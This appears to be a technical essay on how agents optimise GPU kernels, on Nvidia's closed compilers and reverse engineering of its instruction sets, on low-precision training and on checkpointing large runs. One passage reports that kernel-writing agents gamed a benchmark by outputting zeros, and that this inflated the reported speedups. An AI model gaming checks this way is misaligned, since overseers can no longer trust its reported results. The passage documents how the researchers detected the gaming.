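Ease of learning matters less for an agent than for a person, but every failed attempt takes time. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) examined one run in which compiling, running and profiling kernels took 79% of the time and generating the model's output took 21%. The researchers, all at Nvidia, therefore designed a small language, µCUTLASS, that makes invalid kernels harder to write.

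An agent using µCUTLASS writes 10 to 20 lines that name the operation, number format, tile shape and schedule. A compiler rejects impossible combinations and produces the C++ code for CUTLASS, Nvidia's open library of kernel templates. The µCUTLASS grammar takes about 170 lines, so it fits in the agent's instructions. Hari and colleagues gave agents 40 attempts at each of 59 problems on an H100. The speeds below are averages relative to PyTorch.

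| Model | Without the language | With µCUTLASS | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 times | 1.27 times | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 times | 1.69 times | 2.0-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 times | 2.85 times | 1.4-fold |

The language helped every model, but the strongest one least. Hari and colleagues also gave agents "speed-of-light" guidance, an estimate of the shortest time the chip could need, calculated much like the roofline described earlier. With both aids, GPT-5-mini reached 1.56 times PyTorch's speed and GPT-5 reached 2.07. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from adding the guidance to the language.

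The estimate also helped catch cheating, because a kernel that runs well below the minimum time has probably skipped some of the work. In one problem, the prescribed steps produce zero for any input, and agents often discovered this and wrote kernels that only output zeros. Hari and colleagues dropped that problem. Without their checks on the others, some of the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

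µCUTLASS covers only certain operations, mainly matrix multiplications and convolutions. Ye and colleagues, at Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, built a more general system called Cake. In its language, the agent names groups of threads, gives each a job and declares the buffers and barriers between them. The compiler works out the addresses and checks the plan before any code runs. If it finds a fault, it reports which part of the program is wrong, whereas a CUDA kernel with the same fault might simply hang.

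To test the language, Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a B200 kernel for one step of *k*-means, a method of sorting data into clusters. With 80 million tokens per run, the median result was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned Triton kernel when the agent used Cake's language, and 0.93 times as fast when it wrote CUDA and PTX directly. Each approach had only three runs, and the ranges overlapped (1.04 to 1.21 with Cake, 0.85 to 1.15 without). All the Cake runs had levelled off by then but none of the others had, so direct CUDA might have caught up with more tokens.

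Agents can also do well in existing languages. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes a joint experiment by Nvidia and Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. A planning agent assigned 235 kernel problems to other agents, which worked for three weeks on 27 B200 GPUs. They wrote in CUDA with PTX and, in separate runs, in CuTe DSL. The baseline was PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. The agents beat it on 149 problems, and the average speedup over all 235 was 1.38 times.

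Because CuTe DSL was new, models had little public code to train on, and the agents had to learn it from the documentation. Lin and colleagues don't report separate results for the two languages, so the experiment can't show which one suited the agents better. One matrix multiplication kernel written directly in CUDA C++ reached 86% of cuBLAS's speed and was up to 9% faster on some small matrices.

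A purpose-built language seems to save agents a lot of trial and error, but the advantage probably shrinks as models improve. If it disappears, agents may write PTX directly and kernel languages may fall out of use, as Sul and Ré forecast. People who wanted to understand the kernels would then need more low-level skill than Triton users have now. If the languages survive, people will have less code to read. Cake's version of FlashAttention-4's forward pass runs as fast as the original and takes 430 lines, against 2,369 for the original's main code, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same things.

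But readers of the shorter version would have to trust Cake's compiler, and agents do most of the work on that too. People describe the checks they want, agents write and maintain them, and people approve the changes before they go in. When a type of failure recurs, agents can add a rule to catch it. Only a small group of experts could do this compiler work before. Ye and colleagues don't report how many people approve the changes or how closely they read them, and they describe what the compiler checks but not its internal methods.

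They have also submitted some of Cake's kernels to FlashInfer. The submitted code is ordinary CUDA, so FlashInfer's users don't need Cake. A maintainer repairing one of these kernels without Cake would need to know about threads, shared memory and barriers to work on the generated CUDA.

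## What closed libraries and undocumented instruction sets hide

The CUDA source of a kernel doesn't show exactly what an Nvidia chip will do. Two closed programs translate the source into machine instructions. Nvidia publishes very little about those instructions, so experts outside the company have to work out the rest by experiment.

### From PyTorch down to the firmware

The software for an Nvidia chip gets harder to inspect toward the bottom of the stack:

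| Level | Source code | What outsiders can read about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | Open | Manuals and the code |
| CUTLASS and NCCL | Open | Manuals and the code |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Closed | How to call them |
| `cicc`, which turns CUDA into PTX | Closed | How to run it |
| PTX | None (a language) | A detailed manual |
| `ptxas`, which turns PTX into SASS | Closed | How to run it |
| SASS | None (a language) | Instruction names and brief descriptions |
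| Firmware | Closed | Very little |

Outsiders can guess more about one of the closed compilers, `cicc`, than about the other, `ptxas`. `cicc` is based on LLVM, which is open source, so much of it has a public counterpart. According to grigoryevko's *CICC v13.0*, it has about 400 standard LLVM components and 35 that Nvidia added. `ptxas` contains no LLVM code.

NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8* lists the PTX instructions and the chips that accept them. But when `ptxas` turns a PTX program into SASS, it decides which physical registers hold the program's values, the final order of the instructions and how long each one waits.

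Nvidia supplies a disassembler that turns its machine code, SASS, into readable text, but no public assembler to turn the text back into machine code for recent data-centre chips. The text can also be incomplete. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) reports different machine instructions that the disassembler prints identically. In one instruction for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the disassembler leaves out a modifier that bit 18 controls.

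SASS instructions also carry scheduling bits, which set how long the chip waits before starting the next instruction. Suppose an addition takes four clock cycles and the next instruction needs the result. If the bits specify a wait of two cycles, the next instruction reads an old value, and the chip reports no error. According to the project page of *basalt*, an unofficial checking tool, Nvidia offers nothing that reads these bits back and tests whether they are safe. On the Blackwell chips that basalt covers, a wait of zero makes the chip wait for all outstanding results. A checker that treated zero as no wait would reject correct programs.

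Firmware runs on small control processors inside the GPU and handles jobs such as starting the chip. Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but it distributes the firmware only as signed binary files.

### The gaps in AMD's documentation

AMD keeps its firmware closed, but it publishes manuals for its instruction sets, and its compiler is open source. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that the manual for AMD's AI chips doesn't explain how to avoid bank conflicts, which can make a kernel much slower.

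A core's shared memory is divided into banks, and threads that need different addresses in the same bank have to access it one at a time. The chip serves each group of 64 threads in phases, and only threads in the same phase can delay each other this way. A programmer therefore has to know which threads share a phase to arrange data well.

Hu and colleagues wrote a small program to find which threads share a phase. It makes two threads use the same bank and checks for a conflict, which occurs only if they do. Covering every pair takes 2,016 tests. A second program finds the number of banks by keeping one thread on bank 0 and moving the other along until the conflict comes back.

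One 128-bit read instruction uses 64 memory banks and runs in four phases. Threads 0–3, 12–15 and 20–27 share the first phase, a grouping that engineers would be unlikely to guess. A 96-bit read uses 32 banks and eight phases, so what an engineer learns about one instruction may not apply to the next.

### Timing, disassembling and assembling

Outsiders use similar tests, known as microbenchmarks, on Nvidia's chips. A common one runs a chain of instructions, each of which uses the result of the one before. If 1,000 multiplications in a chain take 4,000 cycles, each takes four. If 1,000 independent multiplications take 1,000 cycles, the chip can start a new one every cycle.

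*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports chain tests of Blackwell's new matrix instructions. For the tile sizes tested, a single instruction took between about a third and an eleventh as long as on the H100's generation. Timings like these help a programmer schedule a kernel, but they don't explain how the hardware works. The staff of a university course on accelerated computing had to publish a correction about the L1 cache on Nvidia's chips, and they write in the class's *Errata* that they are still trying to understand how the cache performs.

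Disassembly shows which instructions the compiler chose, but a programmer also needs an assembler to change them. Scott Gray wrote one at Nervana Systems, called MaxAs, for Nvidia's Maxwell chips of 2014. According to Gai, Gray worked out the encoding rules by hand and tested them by disassembling one of Nvidia's own cuBLAS files and reassembling it without an error. MaxAs also had rules for setting the scheduling bits.

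In 2018, Zhe Jia and colleagues at the investment firm Citadel used timing and disassembly to describe Volta, Nvidia's first generation with tensor cores, and compared it with three earlier generations. A year later they found that Volta's successor, Turing, kept the same encodings for common instructions, so some of this knowledge applies to more than one generation of chips.

Gai has automated much of the work on encodings. His program, F2Asm, learns from pairs of disassembled text and original machine code. Suppose an 8-bit instruction is encoded as 01000011 when it uses register 4, 01010011 with register 5 and 01100011 with register 6. The program combines the three encodings bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1, which gives 01110011. Combining the numbers 4, 5 and 6 in binary the same way gives 7, so this must be the encoding for register 7, which was not among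 the program's examples. If no combination of known examples produces the instruction it needs, the program gives no answer.

F2Asm learned from about 213 million real instructions, each 128 bits long. It then exactly rebuilt the machine code in all 3,225 test files, 3.4 billion bytes, for chips from the H100's generation to Rubin. The files came partly from cuBLAS and cuDNN. This test shows that the encodings are right, but most of the test files had also supplied the examples F2Asm learned from. When Gai tried it on code from two libraries it had not learned from, it could encode 81.5% of the instructions in one and 85.4% in the other, and it needed more examples for the rest. It also can't choose scheduling bits, so the programmer has to supply them.

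Other researchers are studying what the instructions do. Avalos and Rogers, in *EoSS*, extracted instruction lists from data inside Nvidia's own tools and ran the instructions on real chips. For each of seven architectures, from Volta to Blackwell, they recovered between 443 and 1,239 instruction classes that worked. Some have effects that programmers can't produce in PTX.

`ptxas` itself is harder to decipher. In grigoryevko, *Methodology*, a programmer describes running version 13.0 through a decompiler, which turns machine code into rough C code. The decompiler recovered 39,881 of the 40,185 functions, but almost none had names. The programmer has identified about 200 key functions, around 30 of them with certainty, and has at most a rough idea of what the rest do. A new release moves nearly every function to a different address, although the algorithms usually stay the same.

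One of the 200 reads a file called `bugspec.txt` and deliberately puts errors into the code that `ptxas` is compiling, such as wrong registers or memory addresses that are off by 16 bytes. Nvidia presumably uses it to test its own checks. According to grigoryevko, the file only has to be in the working directory, and `ptxas` prints a message if it isn't there. Ordinary compilations print no such message, so a hidden setting probably has to turn the feature on first, which people can miss when they read decompiled code.

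### Three tricks below the documentation

DeepSeek's matrix library altered the machine code that Nvidia's assembler, `ptxas`, produced. Its engineers had noticed that an 8-bit CUTLASS kernel ran faster when compiled with version 12.3 of Nvidia's compiler than with version 12.2 (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, *DeepGEMM*, 2025). They compared the machine code, called SASS, from the two versions and found that one bit had flipped in a regular pattern across a series of addition instructions.

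The engineers learned from unofficial assemblers that this was the yield bit, which lets another group of threads take a turn. They wrote a script that set the same pattern in their own kernels' multiply-and-add instructions. They also had to flip a second bit, because a group of threads that gives up its turn can't reuse the register values it had cached. Some kernels became more than 10% faster, though the engineers called their explanation "just a guess".

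The trick was useful for about five months. DeepSeek dropped it in July 2025 because version 12.9 of Nvidia's compiler arranged the instructions that way automatically, according to a later edition of *DeepGEMM*.

DeepSeek's communication library, DeepEP, relied on undocumented PTX behaviour. The library has to read data that other GPUs are still changing, which normally requires a slow read, because a fast one may return an old copy from a cache. *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes trying an instruction meant for data that never changes. The instruction was much faster but could return wrong results.

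They then learned from Nvidia's PTX documentation that on the H100's generation, the cache this instruction uses is part of the L1 cache. They guessed that adding an option that tells the chip not to keep data in L1 would prevent old copies. The instruction became:

`ld.global.nc.L1::no_allocate.L2::256B`

The instruction passed DeepSeek's tests on those chips, but Nvidia doesn't promise that it will work, and DeepSeek is again guessing at why it does. If a future chip treated the option only as a hint, the kernel could mix old and new numbers without reporting an error. DeepEP has a setting that turns the instruction off, and its roadmap includes removing such instructions. An engineer who came across this line without DeepSeek's note would have trouble telling whether it was a mistake.

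The third discovery came from Triton in 2025, when a developer noticed that an 8-bit attention kernel gained 100 teraflops or more when its name contained "cutlass". dsl-learn's *CUDA black magic* lets anyone reproduce this with two PTX files that differ only in the function's name.

That December, maknee's *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* traced the effect to `ptxas`, which produced different SASS from identical PTX. In one matrix kernel, the name made `ptxas` spread loads from shared memory among the arithmetic instructions, and registers per thread rose from 188 to 214. To test whole programs, maknee overwrote the word "cutlass" inside a copy of `ptxas` so it could no longer recognise the name.

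One CUTLASS example lost 20% of its speed without the special treatment, FlashAttention-2 lost at most 1%, and some kernels ran faster without it. The programs passed their own checks either way. Nvidia may have tuned a risky optimisation for its own library and used the name to avoid applying it to other code, though this is speculation. A programmer who renamed a function while tidying up could slow it down and find nothing in the CUDA or PTX to explain why.

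### Secret knowledge and the people who recover it

These discoveries support the earlier argument that outsiders can't lose a full understanding of the stack, because they don't have one. Nvidia has the source code and presumably internal manuals, so much of this knowledge is secret rather than tacit. The company could publish it, or a government could demand it. But if Nvidia's engineers stopped learning how `ptxas` works, nobody else could take over.

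Few outsiders have recovered even part of this knowledge, and others depend on their work. DeepSeek's engineers could interpret the flipped bit only because earlier programmers had written and published unofficial assemblers. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a reading list for developers of open-source graphics drivers, includes a collection of reverse-engineered notes that covers only Maxwell and earlier chips. Avalos and Rogers write that each research project has had to rediscover the encodings and build its own tools. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, Chen and Patel (2026) say that no detailed white paper exists for the data-centre version of this newer generation, and that their team spent months of engineering time measuring it.

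More of the work is now written down, which makes these people somewhat easier to replace. Gai and maknee published their code, and Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) explains details of memory synchronisation that the group found while tuning its kernels. A newcomer can start from these, but can't easily learn from them the habit of comparing two compiled files when one is unexpectedly fast.

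### What agents have found so far

Agents have begun to find faults in `ptxas` without understanding how it works. Justin Lebar, who had worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, had an agent write a fuzzer and never looked at the fuzzer's code. The fuzzer generates random code, compiles it and checks that the result still does the same thing. Lebar (2026) reports in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* that within three days he had 40 programs that `ptxas` compiled incorrectly, and about 80 a week later, though some probably had the same cause. The agent chose which instructions to test, cut each failing program down to a short example and changed the fuzzer so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug.

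He found bugs in AMD's compiler at about the same rate, and AMD had fixed five of them by the time he published. Because the compiler is open source, he could apply those fixes immediately and could have repaired an urgent bug himself, whereas `ptxas` users have to wait for Nvidia.

Because the code behind AMD's compiler is open source, Lebar could also ask Claude to read it, and Claude reported a bug about every four minutes. The reported bugs were less serious on average, and some weren't real. He couldn't do the same with `ptxas` because he had only the binary, but he wondered whether an agent with a large enough budget could find bugs by reading its machine code.

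There is less evidence that agents can recover an undocumented instruction set by themselves. Gai designed his software so that a coding agent could add support for a new chip, but he hasn't demonstrated this. An earlier system, CuAsmRL, used machine learning to reorder SASS instructions in already optimised Triton kernels. Gai reports that it made them 9% faster on average on GPUs of the A100's generation. However, CuAsmRL relied on an unofficial assembler that people had written.

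Nvidia's licence limits this work for people and agents alike. It forbids users of the CUDA toolkit to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of it, or to do the same to the compiler's output in order to translate that output for another company's chips. Programmers routinely inspect their own kernels with a disassembler that Nvidia supplies, but the licence appears to prohibit decompiling `ptxas`. In the European Union, however, the law lets a licensed user test a program to learn how it works, and decompile parts of it when necessary to make other software work with it, whatever the contract says.

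## Low-precision arithmetic and the knowledge it takes

A programmer who knows what every instruction does can still get bad results, because a chip rounds nearly every number it computes. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and are faster to multiply, so AI developers have moved much of the arithmetic in training from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and recently to 4. Each reduction increases the rounding error that programmers have to manage.

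### Range and spacing

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction. More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together. A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap just above 1 |
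| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has the same range as FP32 but much coarser spacing between values. FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

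The gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In BF16, the gap is 1 between 128 and 256, and 2 between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and ties are usually rounded to the number whose last bit is 0, which is 256. A program that adds up a thousand 1s in BF16, one at a time, therefore gets stuck at 256.

The order of the additions matters too. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. If GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the same program can give slightly different answers on the same data. A kernel can fix the order, but this usually makes it slower. Even then, it may divide its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one request can depend on how many others the server is handling. An engineer who sees two results differ in the last digits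 has to decide whether a different order of additions caused this or something is broken.

A program can fix the stuck sum by keeping the total in a wider format. An FP32 total can reach 16.8 million before adding 1 no longer changes it, which is why tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. The program can also keep each sum short. If it adds the thousand 1s in ten groups of a hundred and then adds the ten results, BF16 gives exactly 1,000.

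### One scale for each block

Very small formats also have too little range. Suppose a table contains 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 12. To fit the 12 into FP4, whose largest number is 6, a program has to divide the whole table by 2. The smallest nonzero number it can then represent is 1, so the other three numbers round to 0.

Block scaling avoids this by giving each short run of numbers its own scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by a team at Nvidia, describes the two 4-bit versions that Blackwell chips support. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and each block's scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an E4M3 number, with an additional FP32 scale for the whole table.

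If the 12 is in a different block, the ideal scale for the three small numbers is 0.06/6, or 0.01. MXFP4 has to round that up to 1/64, which turns the numbers into 0.0078, 0.031 and 0.063. NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.01004, which gives 0.0100, 0.0301 and 0.0603. NVFP4 is more accurate but uses a quarter of a bit more per number (4.5 bits, including the block's scale, instead of 4.25). In Nvidia's test on a model with 8 billion parameters, MXFP4 needed 36% more training text to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

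### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

In December 2024, DeepSeek published the first detailed recipe for training a very large model mostly in 8-bit floating point (FP8). The model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), no earlier open large model had used FP8 for training. Closed laboratories may have done so earlier without disclosing it.

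Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), by researchers outside DeepSeek, points out that if the existing methods had been stable enough, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own kernels. At their finest, those methods gave each row of a table its own scale. DeepSeek gave one to every 128 numbers in the activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and one to every 128 × 128 block of weights. With so few numbers sharing a scale, DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout, whereas others had used E5M2, which has a wider range but is less precise, in the backward pass.

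The engineers also found that the H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they multiply 8-bit numbers. With 14 bits, a total that reaches 16,384 no longer changes when 1 is added. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a maximum error of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. Some FP8 software used this limited precision by default.

DeepSeek's remedy was to keep the sums short. After every 128 products, the kernel copies the partial total to ordinary registers, multiplies it by the block's scale and adds it to an FP32 total. This takes time, so two groups of threads alternate, with one copying while the other multiplies. DeepSeek chose 128 because it was the shortest interval that improved accuracy without slowing the kernel much.

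DeepSeek tested low-precision training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training. It did not also train the full DeepSeek-V3 in BF16, so the gap for that model is unknown. DeepSeek kept the embedding, output, normalisation and attention parts in higher precision, along with the part that chooses experts.

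DeepSeek tried scaling the activation gradients in 128 × 128 blocks, like the weights, which would have saved work in the backward pass. But a 16-billion-parameter model trained that way on around 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning that its loss rose out of control. DeepSeek suspects this happened because a few tokens have far larger gradients than their neighbours, and a large block forces them all to share a scale.

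Blackwell's tensor cores now apply block scales themselves, so kernel writers no longer have to build that part of DeepSeek's method in software.

### Training in 4 bits

In a 2025 paper, Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and an FP8 version for comparison. The gap between the two models' losses stayed below 1% for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5%. Scores on most tests were similar (62.58% and 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning), but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding, a difference Nvidia suspects was noise.

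"4-bit training" uses 4-bit arithmetic for only part of the computation. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, those in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks. It also kept attention, embeddings and normalisation in BF16 or FP32, and the master copy of the weights in FP32. When Nvidia put every linear layer into FP4, training diverged.

The recipe has three other parts:

- Stochastic rounding, for gradients. Ordinary rounding turns 2.4 into 2 every time, so the error builds up. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with a probability of 40% and 2 otherwise, so the average is right.
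- Hadamard transforms, which spread out extreme values. The pair (8, 0) becomes roughly (5.7, 5.7), which is easier to store in FP4. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a dot product leaves the answer unchanged.
- Square blocks of 16 × 16 for the weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded numbers.

The reasons for these techniques are clear, but Nvidia had to experiment to find out where each one helps. Stochastic rounding is essential for gradients in the 12-billion-parameter model but harmful in the forward pass. The paper lists 38 people under numerics and evaluation alone.

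In 2026 Nvidia used the recipe on a much larger model, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap with BF16 of less than 0.4%. Nvidia estimated this by switching copies of the partly trained model to BF16 at three points. This takes less compute than a full BF16 run but is less conclusive, because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. Training later diverged, and switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so the number format probably wasn't the cause, though it could have harmed the model before the switch.

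Other researchers have improved the recipe without settling which parts matter. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's method and 0.59% with an added correction for extreme values. Removing stochastic rounding from the improved version raised the gap to 0.66%, and removing the protection for the last four layers raised it to 0.91%.

The most careful comparison is *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Nvidia. Their best recipe ended within 0.81% of BF16 on a 30-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens. With every layer in 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The researchers write that the field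 still has "no definitive solution".

A reliable test therefore needs a long run, which is expensive. The 8-billion-parameter model needed about 1.4 × 10²² operations to reach the point of divergence, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take about 10,000 hours to do this, which would cost about $25,000 at the price assumed earlier. People who have watched many such runs learn which early signs to distrust.

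### The missing token at Anthropic

Two faults that engineers have traced to their causes help show what this knowledge consists of. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one in the company's software for serving Claude on TPUs.

To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was set to zero, which should make the model always choose it. They added a workaround.

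The cause was a disagreement about rounding. Claude calculated the probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector unit works natively in FP32, and the XLA compiler may convert some operations to FP32 to save time. The setting that allows this is on by default. Suppose the highest probability is 0.4010. BF16 rounds it to 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, then the best token fails the test. (The real code was more complicated, because the candidates were spread over many chips.)

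By August 2025, eight months after the workaround, the engineers had a small program that reproduced the mismatch. They may not have been looking all that time, since the workaround kept working. Late that month they deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the code used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made the search return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

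Anthropic's engineers reduced the problem to a short program that gave the right answer on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU, and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the search. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on September 4, nine days after deploying it, and for another on September 12. It also switched to an exact search, which its engineers had found was no longer much slower. On September 12, the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the engineers had identified the causes of the quality problems.

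Finding these faults required knowing how the sampling code works, which precision the chip handles best and what the compiler does by default. It also required access to the people who wrote the search. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before deployment, but the evaluations did not show the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Two unrelated faults in the same weeks made the reports harder to interpret. The engineers who removed the workaround made their mistake even though they understood the first fault well.

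### Two years of exploding training runs

The other fault occurred even though every operation rounded its result according to the rules. From 2023, people training GPT-2, a small language model, with FlashAttention in BF16 reported that the loss sometimes exploded after several thousand steps. Switching to ordinary attention or to FP32 helped, but nobody had explained why. More than two years after the first reports, Qiu and Yao (2025), two researchers at Tsinghua University, traced the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

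They first recorded the exact order of the training data in a run that failed, so that every later run would see the same data. Then they changed one thing at a time:

1. Turning off tiling made no difference, so FlashAttention's block-by-block method was not to blame.
2. Using ordinary attention in the second layer alone prevented the failure.
3. The backward pass needs one number per token that FlashAttention calculates from the attention output, to save work. Calculating it another way also prevented the failure, which pointed to errors in the output.
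4. Computing the output in FP32 for six of the twelve attention heads was enough.
5. Within the output, the errors came from the step that multiplies the weights by V and adds up the results.

The errors in that sum jumped wherever a weight was exactly 1 before the final division. The token with the highest score gets this weight because the kernel's subtraction reduces its score to 0, and *e*⁰ is 1. If several tokens tie for the highest score, the kernel adds several entries of V at full size.

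In the affected columns, V was mostly negative. BF16 numbers between −2 and −4 are multiples of 1/64, so the sum of two of them is too. Beyond −4, BF16 can hold only multiples of 1/32, so many sums fall exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Normally such ties round up about as often as down, and the errors roughly cancel. Here, small negative contributions from other tokens pushed the sum just past the halfway point, so it rounded away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's example, the true sum is −4.70399, just past the halfway point of −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875.

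A single error of 0.015 is harmless. But these errors were all negative, and the gradients in the same columns tended to be negative too, so their products were consistently positive. The resulting errors in the weight updates had a similar pattern from one step to the next, so they accumulated until some weights grew far too large and the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao's fix changes only rows in which several scores tie for the maximum. In those rows, it subtracts a different amount so that every weight is below 1. In exact arithmetic, the final division cancels this change. With the fix, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without exploding. The same failure occurred on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. But Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2, and other models may fail for other reasons.

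Comparing the kernel's output with a reference, within the usual tolerance, would not have revealed the problem. To find it, someone had to know how the backward pass uses the output, how binary addition breaks ties and how weight updates accumulate, which are usually three different people's specialities. Each test in the sequence was simple once somebody had thought of it, but a manual can't easily teach someone what to test next.

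### What is written down, and what agents might find

Much of this knowledge was once tacit, but the people who found it have published it. Qiu and Yao released their code and describe their method as a blueprint for addressing similar faults. DeepSeek published its 8-bit kernels, and surveys such as *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) collect the scaling methods. Nvidia put its 4-bit recipe into Transformer Engine, an open library.

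Other developers can use that library without inventing anything. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model with it on about 4.5 trillion tokens, roughly 20% faster than in BF16, before switching to BF16 for the rest of the run. The developers did not protect the first and last layers. This is compatible with Agrusa and colleagues' result, because the model that diverged in their test was larger and had a different design. But anyone adapting the recipe to a new model cannot be sure beforehand which layers need protection.

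Agents can probably find some of these faults. A fuzzer like Lebar's could have caught the faulty search at Anthropic if it had tried the right batch sizes, because the same code gave different answers on two processors. It would not have caught the FlashAttention failure, because no single operation was wrong.

An agent could also work through a sequence of experiments like Qiu and Yao's, since each run either explodes or doesn't. They used a small model and four A100s, which would make many attempts affordable. They list automatic tools for detecting such instabilities as future work. A 4-bit run that fails only after 300 billion tokens would be much harder for an agent to investigate, because it would have to do the same long runs as a person, or guess well enough to need only a few.

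## Keeping a large training run going

A training run on tens of thousands of accelerators stops every few hours, usually because hardware has broken. In ordinary (synchronous) training, all the accelerators must exchange gradients before any can start the next step, so one dead chip among 16,000 holds up all the rest. Engineers prepare for this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else the run needs to continue. After a failure, they or their software find the faulty machine, swap in a spare and restart the run from the latest checkpoint.

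### The arithmetic of failures

Suppose one accelerator fails on average every 50,000 hours, or about six years. A group of 16,000 then has a failure on average every 50,000/16,000 hours, or just over three hours. The chance that the group runs for a whole day without a failure is about 1 in 2,000.

The 50,000-hour figure comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, which derives it from Meta's training of Llama 3. Epoch AI counted all 419 unexpected interruptions in that run, including those caused by software bugs. Counting only GPU faults would give about 79,000 hours. Some clusters are much less reliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or one failure per 8,100 GPU-hours.

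A run loses time in three ways. It pauses to save each checkpoint, it has to repeat the work done since the last one, and it stands idle during the restart. If a save takes *c* minutes, the run saves every *t* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes and a restart takes *R* minutes, the share of time lost is roughly:

c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The middle term contains a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Epoch AI's model has the first two terms. Their sum is smallest when *t* = √(2*cM*). With 16,000 chips, *M* is 187.5 minutes, so if a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval is about 14 minutes. The table shows what happens with other choices.

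| Chips | Pause per save | Time between saves | Restart | Useful share of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 30 seconds | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 78% |
| 16,000 | 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 87% |
| 16,000 | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 93% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 61% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 3 minutes | 85% |

Saving the run's progress faster is enough at 16,000 chips. At 100,000 chips, a failure happens every half hour, so ten-minute restarts alone take up a third of the time.

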